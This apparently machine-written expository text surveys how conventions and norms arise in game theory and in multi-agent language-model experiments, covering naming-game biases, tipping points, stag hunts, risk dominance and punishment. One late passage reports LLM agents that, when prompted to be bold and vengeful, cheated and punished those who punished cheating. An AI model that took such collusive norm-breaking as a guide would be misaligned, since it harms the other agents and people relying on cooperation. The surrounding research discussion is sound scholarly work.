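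They traced the asymmetry in a simpler game with only the letters Q and M. Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time on its first move, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. On its second move it nearly always kept its letter after a match and switched after a mismatch, without favouring either letter overall. The asymmetry appeared on the third move, among agents that had failed to match twice. These agents switched to M 85% of the time if their latest partner had played M, but switched to Q only 45% of the time if that partner had played Q. M therefore gained a small lead, which made matches on M more common and so increased the lead.

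A test of a single agent's first choice cannot reveal such a bias. But the bias comes from how each agent reacts to its history, so an experimenter could find it in a single agent by presenting many different histories. The word "collective" is therefore a better description of how the bias appears than of where it is located.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a committed minority could overturn a convention. They started with populations in which every agent remembered only one of the two letters, then added agents that always played the other. With enough committed agents, the rest of the population switched, because the established letter no longer matched often enough. It took more committed agents to overturn a consensus on the letter that populations usually settled on than a consensus on the other letter.

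The share of committed agents required ranged from 2% for Llama 3, or a single agent in a population of 48, to 67% for Llama 2, which is a majority. Populations of Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. An earlier experiment with people had found a threshold of about 25%. Models released within about a year of one another differed this much, so these figures are a poor guide to how newer models would behave.

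### When the same word always wins

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied how the number of agents affects the outcome. They gave each model every possible history of up to five interactions in a game with two words (1,365 histories) and recorded how likely it was to choose each word next. They then simulated large populations of agents that chose words with these probabilities, because running thousands of language models at once would have taken too much computation.

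The experiments used four models and eleven pairs of words, many of them socially sensitive, such as "man" and "woman". In populations of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, and sometimes created one where they had none. Interaction could also reverse a preference. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more usually settled on "gay". Different models could also move in opposite directions from nearly the same starting point. Given "her" and "his", two models settled on "her" and the other two on "his".

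As populations grew, the favoured word won more often. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 63% of runs in the smallest population shown, and 72%, 98% and 100% in successively larger ones. Above a certain size, every population that reached a consensus chose the same word. This critical size was two agents for Llama 3.1 with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White".

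Small populations are unpredictable because a word that gets ahead by luck can quickly fill most agents' memories. In a large population, lucky streaks for the two words tend to cancel out, so the outcome depends on the slight asymmetry in how the agents respond to their histories. The mathematical analysis by Flint and colleagues shows that a consensus on the losing word would sometimes be stable if a large population reached it, but populations that start without any history never do. In other cases, such a consensus would break down. However, large populations of Llama 3.1 agents often failed to reach any consensus when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

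These results complicate the idea that conventions are arbitrary. By Lewis's definition, the winning word is still a convention, because the payoffs would be just as good if everyone used the other word. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) uses a stricter test, under which similar populations must be able to end up with different patterns, and concludes that above the critical size the shared word is no longer a norm. On either view, a developer who can calculate how the agents respond to their histories could predict the winning word before the agents meet.

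### Whether the models already know the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the original experiment showed conventions emerging spontaneously. The models' training text probably includes some of the large literature on coordination games. A model that recognises the game could reproduce what it has learned about how people play it, and an observer who saw only the choices could not distinguish this from a convention that emerged spontaneously.

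To test whether models recognize the game, Barrie and Törnberg gave its description to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful action, but they were less reliable at predicting that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg note that people can have similar prior knowledge, since economics students are more likely than others to reach equilibrium in coordination games. They suggest testing models on an entirely new game, though it would be difficult to invent one that also interests social scientists.

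They also objected that the experiment's code reduces an agent's stock of words to the last one that matched, which makes later matches more likely and consensus trivial. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer that this step is standard in naming games and does not guarantee consensus across the population. If different pairs first match on different words, agents that keep those words will fail to match with new partners. The later simulations of large populations also count against the objection, because their agents could choose either word at every step and still converged.

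Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the models did not recognise that they were playing in a population. When asked whether they faced one opponent or a whole population, every model tested answered one opponent, in all five repetitions. The advice to repeat whatever worked is good for two players who keep meeting, but it could divide a population into groups that use different letters. Knowing that players should match also does not explain why a model would prefer one letter over another, or why a committed minority can overturn an established convention.

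The reply seems convincing about collective bias and committed minorities, which differ from model to model in ways that no textbook describes. It is less convincing about convergence, because an agent that had learned from its training text to repeat successes and switch after failures would behave much as these agents did. But convergence does not take much, since Shoham and Tennenholtz's agents converged by comparing two totals.

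Anagnou and Salge raise the related concern that the experimenters supplied the payoffs and told the agents to maximise them. Such payoffs are already known to produce conventions, so the experiment shows that language models can sustain a convention when they have a reason to match each other's choices, but not what goals they would pursue without instructions. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) partly addresses this with a naming game that has no rewards and no correct answer. Its 24 GPT-4o agents, choosing among three names, still moved towards a shared one. Agents can therefore move towards a convention without explicit rewards, although their tendency to adopt each other's names may come from training.

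### Signals for players who partly disagree

Conventions can also help players whose interests partly conflict. Verbeek describes two drivers who reach a crossroads at the same time. If both keep going, they crash and each gets 0. If both give way, they lose time and each gets 1. If only one gives way, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 3. Each would rather be the one who keeps going, but both prefer either of these last two outcomes to both giving way.

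The drivers can solve this problem by noticing a difference between them, such as which one is coming from the right. If everyone expects the driver from the right to keep going, the other does best to give way. Priority to the left would work too. The convention works only if each driver's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If one drives an armoured vehicle and doesn't care about a crash, it will keep going whatever the other does, so no convention is needed to decide who goes first.

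The game of chicken has a sharper conflict. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) uses the following payoffs for two cars at a crossing.

| | B stops | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 1, 3.5 |
| A goes | 3.5, 1 | 0, 0 |

There are two equilibria in which one car goes and the other stops. Unlike Verbeek's driver, a driver who stops here would prefer that the other stop too, because its payoff would rise from 1 to 3. So Lewis's condition that everyone prefer everyone to conform fails, even though nobody gains by breaking the pattern alone. Grimalda explains that the economist Robert Sugden drops the requirement of common interest and counts such patterns as conventions. Sugden requires only that there be more than one stable pattern. A pattern is stable if different behaviour by a few agents cannot spread through a population that follows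 it.

Without a signal, the drivers could choose at random. In equilibrium each stops two times in three, and they crash one time in nine. The average payoff is 2.33. An ordinary traffic light, which shows green to one driver at a time, prevents crashes. If each driver gets green half the time, the average payoff is 2.25, slightly lower than with random choice because the drivers never both stop.

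A better signal sometimes shows red to both. Suppose each driver sees only its own light, and the following three combinations are equally likely.

| A's light | B's light | Payoffs if both obey |
|---|---|---|
| red | red | 3, 3 |
| red | green | 1, 3.5 |
| green | red | 3.5, 1 |

A driver who sees green knows that the other sees red and will stop, so going yields 3.5 and stopping yields 3. A driver who sees red knows that the other is equally likely to have red or green. Stopping yields 3 or 1, an average of 2, whereas going yields 3.5 or 0, an average of 1.75. Both drivers therefore do best to obey the signals, even without police or fines, and the average payoff is 2.5.

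This is a correlated equilibrium, a concept the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced. Each player receives a signal, which may be related to the other players' signals, and no player gains by departing from the action its signal indicates as long as the others follow theirs. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' actions are statistically independent.

Showing red to both drivers more often raises their average payoff, but only while each still has reason to obey the signal. If both lights are red half the time, the average payoff is 2.625, and a driver who sees red gains nothing by going. If both lights are red more often than that, a driver who sees red does better by going, because the other driver is likely enough to stop.

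A signal is useful only if the drivers interpret it in compatible ways. Puelma Touzel, building on work by Bryce Morsky and Erol Akçay, therefore models a norm as a pair of beliefs: a prescription of what the agent should do on seeing each signal, and a description of what the opponent will do on seeing each signal. With two signals and two actions, there are four possible prescriptions and four possible descriptions, and so sixteen possible norms.

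An agent has reason to adopt a norm only if the prescription is its best response to the behaviour described. "Always go, because the other driver will always stop" passes this test, since going has a payoff of 3.5 and stopping has a payoff of 3. But if both drivers adopt it, they crash, and the description is false. The description in "Obey your light, because the other driver will obey theirs" remains true when everyone adopts the norm. Here "should" means only that the action serves the agent's own interests, so such a prescription would give a driver no reason to stop if stopping did not serve the driver's interests.

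Agents that learn conventions for settling conflicts do not always find good ones. *Emergence and Stability of Social Conventions in Conflict Situations* reports simulations in which agents developed such conventions through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards, but the conventions' stability and efficiency depended on the agents' payoffs. Puelma Touzel modelled drivers at traffic lights, in a population where norms spread when their followers earn more than average. When both lights were often red, nearly every starting mixture of norms led to drivers obeying the signal, but when both were rarely red, many mixtures led to the opposite norm of going at red and stopping at green.

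Suppose, with the payoffs above, that both lights are red one time in ten and exactly one is red the rest of the time. Drivers who follow the opposite norm crash whenever both lights are red and average about 2.0, while drivers who obey the lights average about 2.3. Yet a driver gains nothing by being the only one to obey, because the other driver will go when the first driver's light is green and will probably stop when it is red.

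## Conventions that leave every agent worse off

Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, but in some coordination games one convention is worse for every agent, and agents can settle on it even though they all prefer the other. The standard example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare without knowing what the other will do. If both hunt stag, they catch one and each gets a payoff of 4. A hunter can catch a hare alone and get 3, but one who hunts stag alone gets 0.

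| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A hunter who switches alone drops from 4 to 3 if both were hunting stag, and from 3 to 0 if both were hunting hare. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, but hare–hare is Pareto-inferior. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, neither hunter is tempted to exploit the other, since the best reply to a stag hunter is to hunt stag, and a hunter chooses hare only out of doubt that the other will hunt stag.

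Hunting hare can be a convention, because each hunter prefers it as long as the other does it, and hunting stag would have worked too. It fits Lewis's stricter definition less well, which requires each person to want the others to conform, because a hare hunter gets a payoff of 3 whatever the other hunts.

### How much doubt is too much

If a hunter thinks the other will hunt stag with probability p, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4p and hunting hare has a payoff of 3, so stag is the better choice only if p is above 75%. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so treats both choices as equally likely, expects only 2 from stag and hunts hare.

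Game theorists call stag–stag the payoff-dominant equilibrium because both players get more there than at hare–hare. Hare–hare is the risk-dominant equilibrium, the safer one when a player is unsure what the other will do. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. Each hunter would lose 1 by deviating from stag–stag, which gives 1 × 1 = 1, and 3 by deviating from hare–hare, which gives 3 × 3 = 9.

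The better equilibrium can also be the risk-dominant one. If a hare were worth only 1, a hunter would lose 3 by deviating from stag–stag and 1 by deviating from hare–hare. Hunting stag would then be the better choice whenever the other hunter was more than 25% likely to join in.

### Why rare mistakes favour the safe convention

Suppose 100 agents play the original game with random partners. At each step, one agent reconsiders and picks the action that pays more against the current mix of stag and hare hunters. If more than 75 agents hunt stag, the others gradually join them, and if fewer than 75 do, everyone ends up hunting hare. Once all the agents do the same thing, no agent can do better by switching alone.

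Suppose an agent occasionally picks the wrong action. If everyone hunts stag, 25 mistakes bring the population to the point where both actions have the same payoff, and from there it can shift to hare. If everyone hunts hare, reaching that point takes 75 mistakes. If each choice has a 1% chance of being a mistake, the probability of 25 in a row is 1 in 10⁵⁰, and the probability of 75 in a row is 1 in 10¹⁵⁰. The population therefore leaves the stag convention far more easily than the hare convention. Over a long enough time, it is about 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely to be all hare as all stag, and the imbalance grows as mistakes become rarer.

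Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) showed in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* that in two-action games like this one, where both players face the same payoffs and there are two such equilibria, the risk-dominant one prevails in the long run when mistakes are rare but never stop. The economist Peyton Young reached the same conclusion that year.

The long run can be very long, however. If all 100 agents hunt stag and 1% of choices are mistakes, the chance of finding 25 hare hunters at any moment is about 1 in 10²⁷. A population that starts with the better convention would therefore keep it in practice. In a group of eight, two mistakes are enough to put the stag convention at risk, so the prediction matters more for small groups. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) credits the economist Glenn Ellison with pointing out how slow these switches can be, and cites later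 work in which they are faster because the population moves mainly between nearby states.

The result also depends on mistakes being equally likely under both conventions. According to *Coalitional stochastic stability*, Bergin and Lipman proved in 1996 that any stable state can prevail under suitably chosen mistake rates. In the example, if hare hunters erred 1% of the time but stag hunters only once in 100 million choices, 25 mistakes by stag hunters would be less likely than 75 by hare hunters, and stag would prevail. It seems more natural to assume that agents avoid mistakes that greatly lower their payoff. This assumption favours hare even more, because an agent who alone makes a mistake loses 3 among hare hunters but only 1 among stag hunters.

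### Agents that like or dislike risk

All of these calculations assume that agents care only about average payoffs. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, gave agents an attitude to risk, set by a number β. An agent values an uncertain payoff R at (1/β) log E[e^(βR)], where E is the average over possible outcomes. A positive β gives more weight to high payoffs, and a negative β to low ones. As β approaches 0, the value approaches the ordinary average.

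Take a stag hunter whose partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, and who will therefore get 4 or 0. The average is 2. An agent with β = 1 values this gamble at about 3.3, more than a certain hare, while an agent with β = −1 values it at only about 0.7. Their formula for the point at which stag becomes worthwhile gives these results for the game above:

| Attitude to risk | Share of stag hunters needed | Long-run convention |
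|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse (β = −1) | 97% | hare |
| Neutral (β = 0) | 75% | hare |
| Risk-seeking (β = 1) | 36% | stag |

The long-run convention switches from hare to stag when the required share falls below 50%, because leaving hare then takes fewer mistakes than leaving stag. In this game, the switch happens at a β of about 0.61. Mohammadi and colleagues proved that, in a large enough population, every game in which one equilibrium pays more and the other has the better worst case has a single such switching point. If one equilibrium is better in both respects, it prevails whatever the agents' attitude to risk.

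A designer could therefore steer agents to the better convention by making them less cautious. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in agents that learned by trial and error. Two agents moved around a 9 by 9 grid, collected resources and then met to play a stag hunt. Each agent scored 4 if both hunted stag, 2 for hunting hare and 0 for hunting stag alone. Less risk-averse pairs learned to hunt stag and reached combined returns of nearly 60 per episode, while more risk-averse pairs settled on hare and reached about 20.

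With these payoffs, an agent that deviates alone from either equilibrium loses 2, so neither equilibrium is strictly risk-dominant. Hunting hare has only one advantage, a better worst-case payoff, but this was enough to attract the cautious agents. Agents with no aversion to risk ended up hunting stag.

The cautious agents, which hunted hare, depended less on their partners. When Gonzales and colleagues made one partner act arbitrarily some of the time, the hare hunters kept most of their usual return, while the stag hunters' return fell sharply. But these results are shares of what each pair earned with a reliable partner, and stag hunters would have to lose about two-thirds of their return before they did worse than the hare hunters. The sharp fall therefore does not by itself make hare the better choice.

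Caution reduced returns much less in a cooking game, where agents with moderate risk aversion earned about as much as risk-neutral ones when they worked with their usual partners. When the partner acted arbitrarily 30% of the time, the risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their return, whereas risk-neutral agents kept less than 40%.

### Language models with unreliable reports

Agents in a stag hunt have less reason to doubt each other if they can communicate and trust what they hear. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, tested language-model agents in stag hunts where some of the reports were false. Each group had up to five copies of one of seven models and played up to four rounds. Hunting stag scored 4 if enough agents did it and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare always scored 2. The agents chose in turn and saw the earlier choices with a one-sentence justification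 for each.

A program secretly reversed the choices of certain agents. If one of them chose stag, the others saw hare, along with a new justification for hare written by the same model. The reversed choice also counted as the agent's move in determining the result.

In the main results, groups of five needed three stag hunters to succeed. Their success rate fell from 97% when the program reversed one agent's choice to 12% when it reversed four. The reversals themselves caused most of this drop, because if all five agents choose stag and the program reverses four of them, only one stag hunter is left. Based on the agents' original choices, the success rate fell only from 97% to 78%.

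The agents did take the reports into account. An agent that had seen only stag reports was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag than one that had seen only hare reports. A simple rule, in which an agent hunts stag when the share of stag reports is high enough, predicted 83% of the choices.

The agents' readiness to hunt stag is weak evidence that language models can overcome the doubt that leads hunters to choose hare. Their prompt included an instruction to help the group coordinate on the "best equilibrium". Stag also has the higher expected payoff in these groups if each of the other four agents is equally likely to choose either action. At least two of them then choose stag 11 times in 16, so stag has an average payoff of 2.75, against 2 for hare. There were also no groups of five without reversed agents for comparison.

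When four of the five agents had their choices reversed, the remaining agent earned an average of 1.44 per round, though it could have earned 2 by always hunting hare. Stag is the better convention only if enough agents can carry out their choices. In a smaller test with three of the models, Liu and colleagues replaced the reversals with random actions, which are closer to the random mistakes in the theory. Groups then succeeded in 82% of first rounds, compared with 61% under reversal, but the difference disappeared by the third round. Four rounds are too few to show which convention agents would settle on in the long run.

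### Earning less than in the worst equilibrium

Some groups of language-model agents do worse than they would in any equilibrium. In an experiment reported in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six agents each started with 40 units and contributed 0, 2 or 4 of them to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reached 120 units, each agent kept what it had not contributed. Otherwise, all six lost their remaining units with a known probability, called the risk.

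At a risk of 90%, the game resembles a stag hunt. If each agent contributes its fair share of 20, the pool reaches the target and each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each has a 10% chance of keeping 40, worth 4 on average. Both outcomes are equilibria, but the second is Pareto-inferior. When the risk is below 50%, agents do best if nobody contributes, which at a risk of 10% leaves each with 36 on average.

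Huynh and colleagues ran groups of six copies of the same model at eleven risk levels from 0% to 100%.

| Model | Average contribution per agent at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Average payoff over all risk levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
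| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

The best possible average was 25.5. Agents that never contributed would have averaged 20, and no model averaged more. Four of the five models contributed roughly the fair share at every risk level above zero. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, groups of people reached the target in half their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

At a range of risk levels from 50% upwards, groups of Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 earned less in most games than they would have in the worst equilibrium, where nobody contributes. Qwen3-235B agents typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so the pool just missed the target. At 60% risk, an agent that does this has a 40% chance of keeping 22 units, an expected payoff of 8.8, compared with 16 if it had contributed nothing. Grok 4.20 agents went on contributing after the pool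 reached the target and kept only about 5 units on average.

A bad convention cannot explain these results. A hunter who follows the hare convention does the best it can, given what the other hunter does. But in the contribution game, when the risk is 60%, any agent can secure an average of 16 by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. An agent that averages less than 16 would have done better to contribute nothing, so its group is not in equilibrium.

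An agent can also get a low payoff because it is mistaken about the others, as when a hunter goes after a stag alone. But Huynh and colleagues point out that no belief about the others can justify contributing once the pool has reached the target or can no longer reach it. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 each played with five scripted partners that never contributed, and each still put in more than 11 units per game after the target was out of reach. The models failed to respond to payoffs, although some of these contributions may come from miscounting, because the prompt did not show the pool's running total.

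When the five scripted partners always contributed their fair share, Qwen3-235B again skipped the last round, and the pool missed the target by 2 units in almost every game. At 90% risk, keeping those 2 units reduced the model's expected payoff from 20 to 2.2.

Concern for the group cannot explain the contributions at zero risk either, because they cost the contributor and helped nobody. The prompt may be partly responsible, since it said the group "must" reach the target and never stated the agent's own goal. When Huynh and colleagues told the agents that only their own final payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed almost nothing at zero risk, but they still contributed about 20 at 10% risk. Extreme caution could explain the contributions at 10%, but they contributed about as much at 90%. When asked separately, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6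 Luna could mostly identify which strategy would earn more, but their contributions hardly changed with the answer.

Copying the highest earners does not always help the group. All members of a group face the same risk, so the agent that contributes least earns the most in the group, even if it made the group fail. Huynh and colleagues simulated populations of six in which agents copied higher earners. Qwen3-235B did best, and at 90% risk groups reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models picked at random. In populations of 30, randomly mixed into groups of six, copying favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk.

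### Leaving an inferior convention

A designer who controls the rules can move a population from hare to stag with a social law that forbids hunting hare. This law would be stable, unlike one against defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, because an agent that expects the others to obey gets 4 by obeying and only 3 by disobeying. Without a designer, an agent that switches to stag alone loses 3.

A population can still change if enough agents keep to the new convention whatever the others do, as in the naming game with language models. The share of such agents at which the rest follow is called the tipping point. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, cite work by Damon Centola and colleagues, including a 2018 experiment with people, that puts the tipping point at 20–30% of the population.

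That figure does not apply to every game. In the stag hunt above, agents that know how many others hunt stag will not join them until the share reaches 75%, so a committed quarter of stag hunters would have no effect. But a committed quarter of hare hunters would be enough to put a stag convention at risk.

Shymanski and colleagues simulated tipping in populations of 100 to 1,600 agents, each linked to a few neighbours. Ordinary agents started with the old convention and copied whatever most of their neighbours did, counting both the current step and a number of remembered steps. Committed agents always used the new convention and sometimes swapped places with a neighbour. The tipping point was the share of committed agents at which half of the whole population ended up with the new convention.

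When the committed agents did not move, they had to make up about 25% of the population to establish the new convention. With even a little movement, about a tenth of that share was enough. On a grid where each agent has four neighbours, an ordinary agent with no memory switches only if at least three neighbours use the new convention. Committed agents that never move may never occupy three of the places around an ordinary agent, but moving ones eventually will, and each agent they convert helps to convert others.

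Longer memory had the opposite effect, because agents that remembered more of the old convention took longer to give it up, though each additional step of memory mattered less. Allowing more time lowered the tipping point, and in many of the simulations the new convention always took over in the end. Population size made almost no difference.

The agents in this simulation have no payoffs and copy their neighbours, so a committed minority could spread a worse convention just as easily as a better one. The model also leaves out the payoff that committed agents give up. In the stag hunt, a committed stag hunter gets 0 instead of 3 every time it meets a hare hunter, until enough of the others have switched. Self-interested agents would rather let others take this loss, although a designer could program a few agents to accept it. The loss is larger if the others punish anyone who departs from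 the convention.

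## Norms that settle conflicts of interest

People usually gain by breaking a norm of cooperation, whereas drivers usually lose by breaking a traffic convention. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Players have reason to defect even when they are certain of each other's cooperation, so sustaining a norm of cooperation requires something beyond shared expectations, such as penalties for defectors or players who care about the norm itself.

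### Penalties from an authority and from peers

The expected penalty for defecting has to cancel the defector's gain, which is 2 against a cooperator and 1 against another defector. The expected penalty is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of receiving it, so a fine of 6 that reaches half of all defectors gives the same expected penalty as a certain fine of 3.

If an outside authority imposes an expected penalty of 3 on every defector, cooperating is better whatever the other player does, as in the earlier example of a fixed penalty.

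| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A defects | 2, 0 | −2, −2 |

Mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium, and neither player needs to know anything about the other.

The result is different if the players do the punishing themselves and only cooperators punish. A defector who meets a cooperator still loses 3, but two defectors don't punish each other.

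| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A defects | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator (3 against 2), and defecting is the best reply to a defector (1 against 0), so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Peer punishment has turned the dilemma into a coordination game much like the stag hunt. If a player thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, the expected payoff is 3p from cooperating and 1 + p from defecting, so cooperating is better only if p is above 50%. Raising the penalty to 5 lowers this threshold to 25%, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium however large the penalty, because nobody imposes it when everyone defects.

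A group whose members can punish can therefore still be stuck in mutual defection. A reliable authority removes that outcome. But if the authority catches so few defectors that the expected penalty falls to 1.5, defecting against a cooperator yields 3.5 and is again the better choice.

Anagnou and Salge describe two markets that show the difference sanctions can make. In the first, trading firms compete to react to price changes a few milliseconds before their rivals. Each has reason to invest in speed whatever the others do, and no firm can punish another for being fast. A dedicated cable cut the round trip for data between Chicago and New York from 16 to 13 milliseconds, microwave links then cut it to 8.5, and the firms never settled on a slower speed. In the other market, a simulation, pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to answer any price cut with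 a temporary price war. They settled on many different prices across 1,000 runs with identical settings.

Anagnou and Salge count a pattern as a norm only if similar groups could have settled on a different one. Cooperation under a perfectly reliable authority fails this test, even though the authority's rule is clearly a prescription. This use of "norm" seems too narrow, but the test does help identify where coordination comes in, namely under peer punishment, which gives the players a coordination problem that the original dilemma did not contain.

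### Preferences that depend on other people

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, explains how a norm can produce a similar change without anyone imposing a penalty. On this account, a rule for situations with conflicting interests is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it applies and prefer to follow it on two conditions:

- They expect enough other people to follow it. Bicchieri calls this an empirical expectation, and it usually comes from what people have seen others do.
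- They believe that enough other people expect them to follow it, typically in the sense of thinking that they ought to. This is a normative expectation. Some people also need to believe that the others may reward or punish them.

A person meets this description if they would return a favour only where people generally return favours and think it right to do so. Someone who brushes their teeth every morning does not, because they would carry on even if everyone else stopped. Bicchieri also separates social norms from moral rules, such as the rule against killing, which most people would want to obey regardless of what others did.

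A norm in this sense can exist even when nobody follows it, because people may be ready to conform but doubt that others will. It can also affect behaviour without anyone doing what it requires. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who repaired their roofs at night so that nobody could offer help they would have to repay. Their secrecy makes sense only if a norm of returning favours existed.

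Bicchieri expresses the preference for conforming as a utility function. For the games considered here, it amounts to:

U_i(s) = π_i(s) − k_i × L(s)

Here s is the combination of actions the players choose, and π_i(s) is player i's ordinary payoff from the table. L(s) is the largest loss that a breach of the norm causes to anyone other than the violator, compared with what they would have received if the violator had conformed. If nobody breaks the norm, L(s) is 0. The non-negative number k_i measures how much player i minds breaches, whether as the violator or the victim.

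In the prisoner's dilemma, the norm requires a player to cooperate if the other does and requires nothing otherwise, so two defectors don't break it. If A defects against a cooperating B, B gets 0 instead of 3, so L is 3. With k equal to 1 for both players, A's utility falls from 5 to 2 and B's from 0 to −3.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| A defects | 2, −3 | 1, 1 |

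This is again a coordination game, and it would be one for any k above 2/3. The only difference from the game with peer punishment is that a cooperator now minds being exploited. This makes cooperation more fragile, because a player will cooperate only if more than 80% sure that the other will, compared with 50% before. Bicchieri puts the threshold at 50% in a similar example with k equal to 2, but the utilities in that example imply about 71%.

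A player who follows the norm may stop after meeting a single defector. The encounter gives it reason to lower its estimate of how many others follow the norm, and the new estimate may fall below its threshold for cooperating. This fits a common finding in experiments with people, where cooperation starts high and declines as participants notice others cheating.

Bicchieri answers the objection that a large enough k would "explain" any amount of cooperation by saying that the account makes predictions about expectations, which experimenters can measure or manipulate. If people cooperate because of a norm, they should stop when they learn that others aren't cooperating, whereas a pure altruist would continue. *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, by Bicchieri and Sontuoso, makes a related point about models in which people simply dislike unequal payoffs. These models account for many experimental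 results, but they cannot represent someone who is kind only to those they believe will be kind in return.

Bicchieri proposes another test, in which people who cooperate when they expect others to must choose between exploiting the other player and being exploited. A benevolent person would rather be exploited if the loss is small, but someone who cooperates only because of the norm has no reason to accept that loss.

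### Who pays for punishing

If the players do not care about the norm for its own sake, someone has to punish defectors, and punishing usually lowers the punisher's own payoff. Suppose a cooperator can give up 1 to take 3 from a defector. A cooperator who meets a defector then gets −1 if it punishes and 0 if it does not. If all cooperators punish, a player now has to be more than two-thirds sure of meeting a cooperator for cooperating to be worthwhile. But each cooperator would prefer to leave the punishing to others.

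A second-order free rider cooperates but never punishes defectors. When nobody defects, it gets the same payoff as the punishers, so such agents can become more common by chance. Once they are common enough, agents can again gain by defecting.

In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod suggested a metanorm as a remedy, meaning a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. An agent does better to punish a defector if punishing lowers its payoff by 1 but letting the defector go would lead to an expected loss of 3 from other agents' punishment. Punishing the lenient also lowers the punisher's payoff, however, so enforcing the metanorm raises the same problem. Axelrod's simulation avoided this regress by giving each agent a single tendency to punish, which applied both to defectors and to those who tolerated them, so an agent could not limit its losses by punishing only defectors.

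Language-model agents can also develop metanorms, though these don't always lead to cooperation, according to an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues that Anagnou and Salge describe. When the experimenters prompted the agents to be very bold and vengeful, in two of ten runs nearly all of them cheated and then punished anyone who punished cheating. The researchers thought the agents treated punishing cheaters as a disturbance of order.

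An agent gives up less when it punishes by refusing to help, since it keeps what it would have given, but onlookers may mistake the refusal for selfishness. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, summarise the theory of this problem. In the simplest model, each agent has a score that rises when it helps and falls when it refuses, and agents help only those with good scores. This protects against ordinary free riders if qb is greater than c, where q is the chance of knowing the recipient's score, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is what the helper gives up. If the helper gives up 1 and the recipient gains 2, agents must know the score more than half the time.

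This simple rule does not protect against agents that help everyone, because they avoid the damage that refusing does to their reputation. Under more robust rules, the effect of a refusal on reputation depends on who was refused. An agent in good standing must refuse to help one in bad standing, and keeps its good standing when it does. With only two grades of reputation, theorists have found eight types of norm that can keep cooperation stable, and all of them treat such refusals as justified punishment.

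A group can also put one member in charge of punishment. In the game in *When Transparency Backfires* (2026), an appointed leader observes what everyone contributes to a shared pool and can fine the others from a budget renewed every round. The members no longer have to decide who will punish, but nobody can fine the leader.

### What a sanction tells onlookers

In the calculations above, a sanction matters because it lowers the target's payoff. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, give more weight to its effect on everyone who sees or hears about it. Their example is telling a friend that the prime minister did something inappropriate. The remark does not hurt the prime minister, who will never hear it, but it influences what the friend will accept from prime ministers and perhaps how the friend votes.

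They define behaviour as normative when a "generically conventional" pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. A sanction is any word or act that conveys approval or disapproval. "Conventional" means that people repeat the pattern because of precedent, and "generic" means that a large group of people, mostly strangers, share it, unlike a custom within one family. For example, a norm against pushing into queues exists where people widely share the habit of showing disapproval when someone does it.

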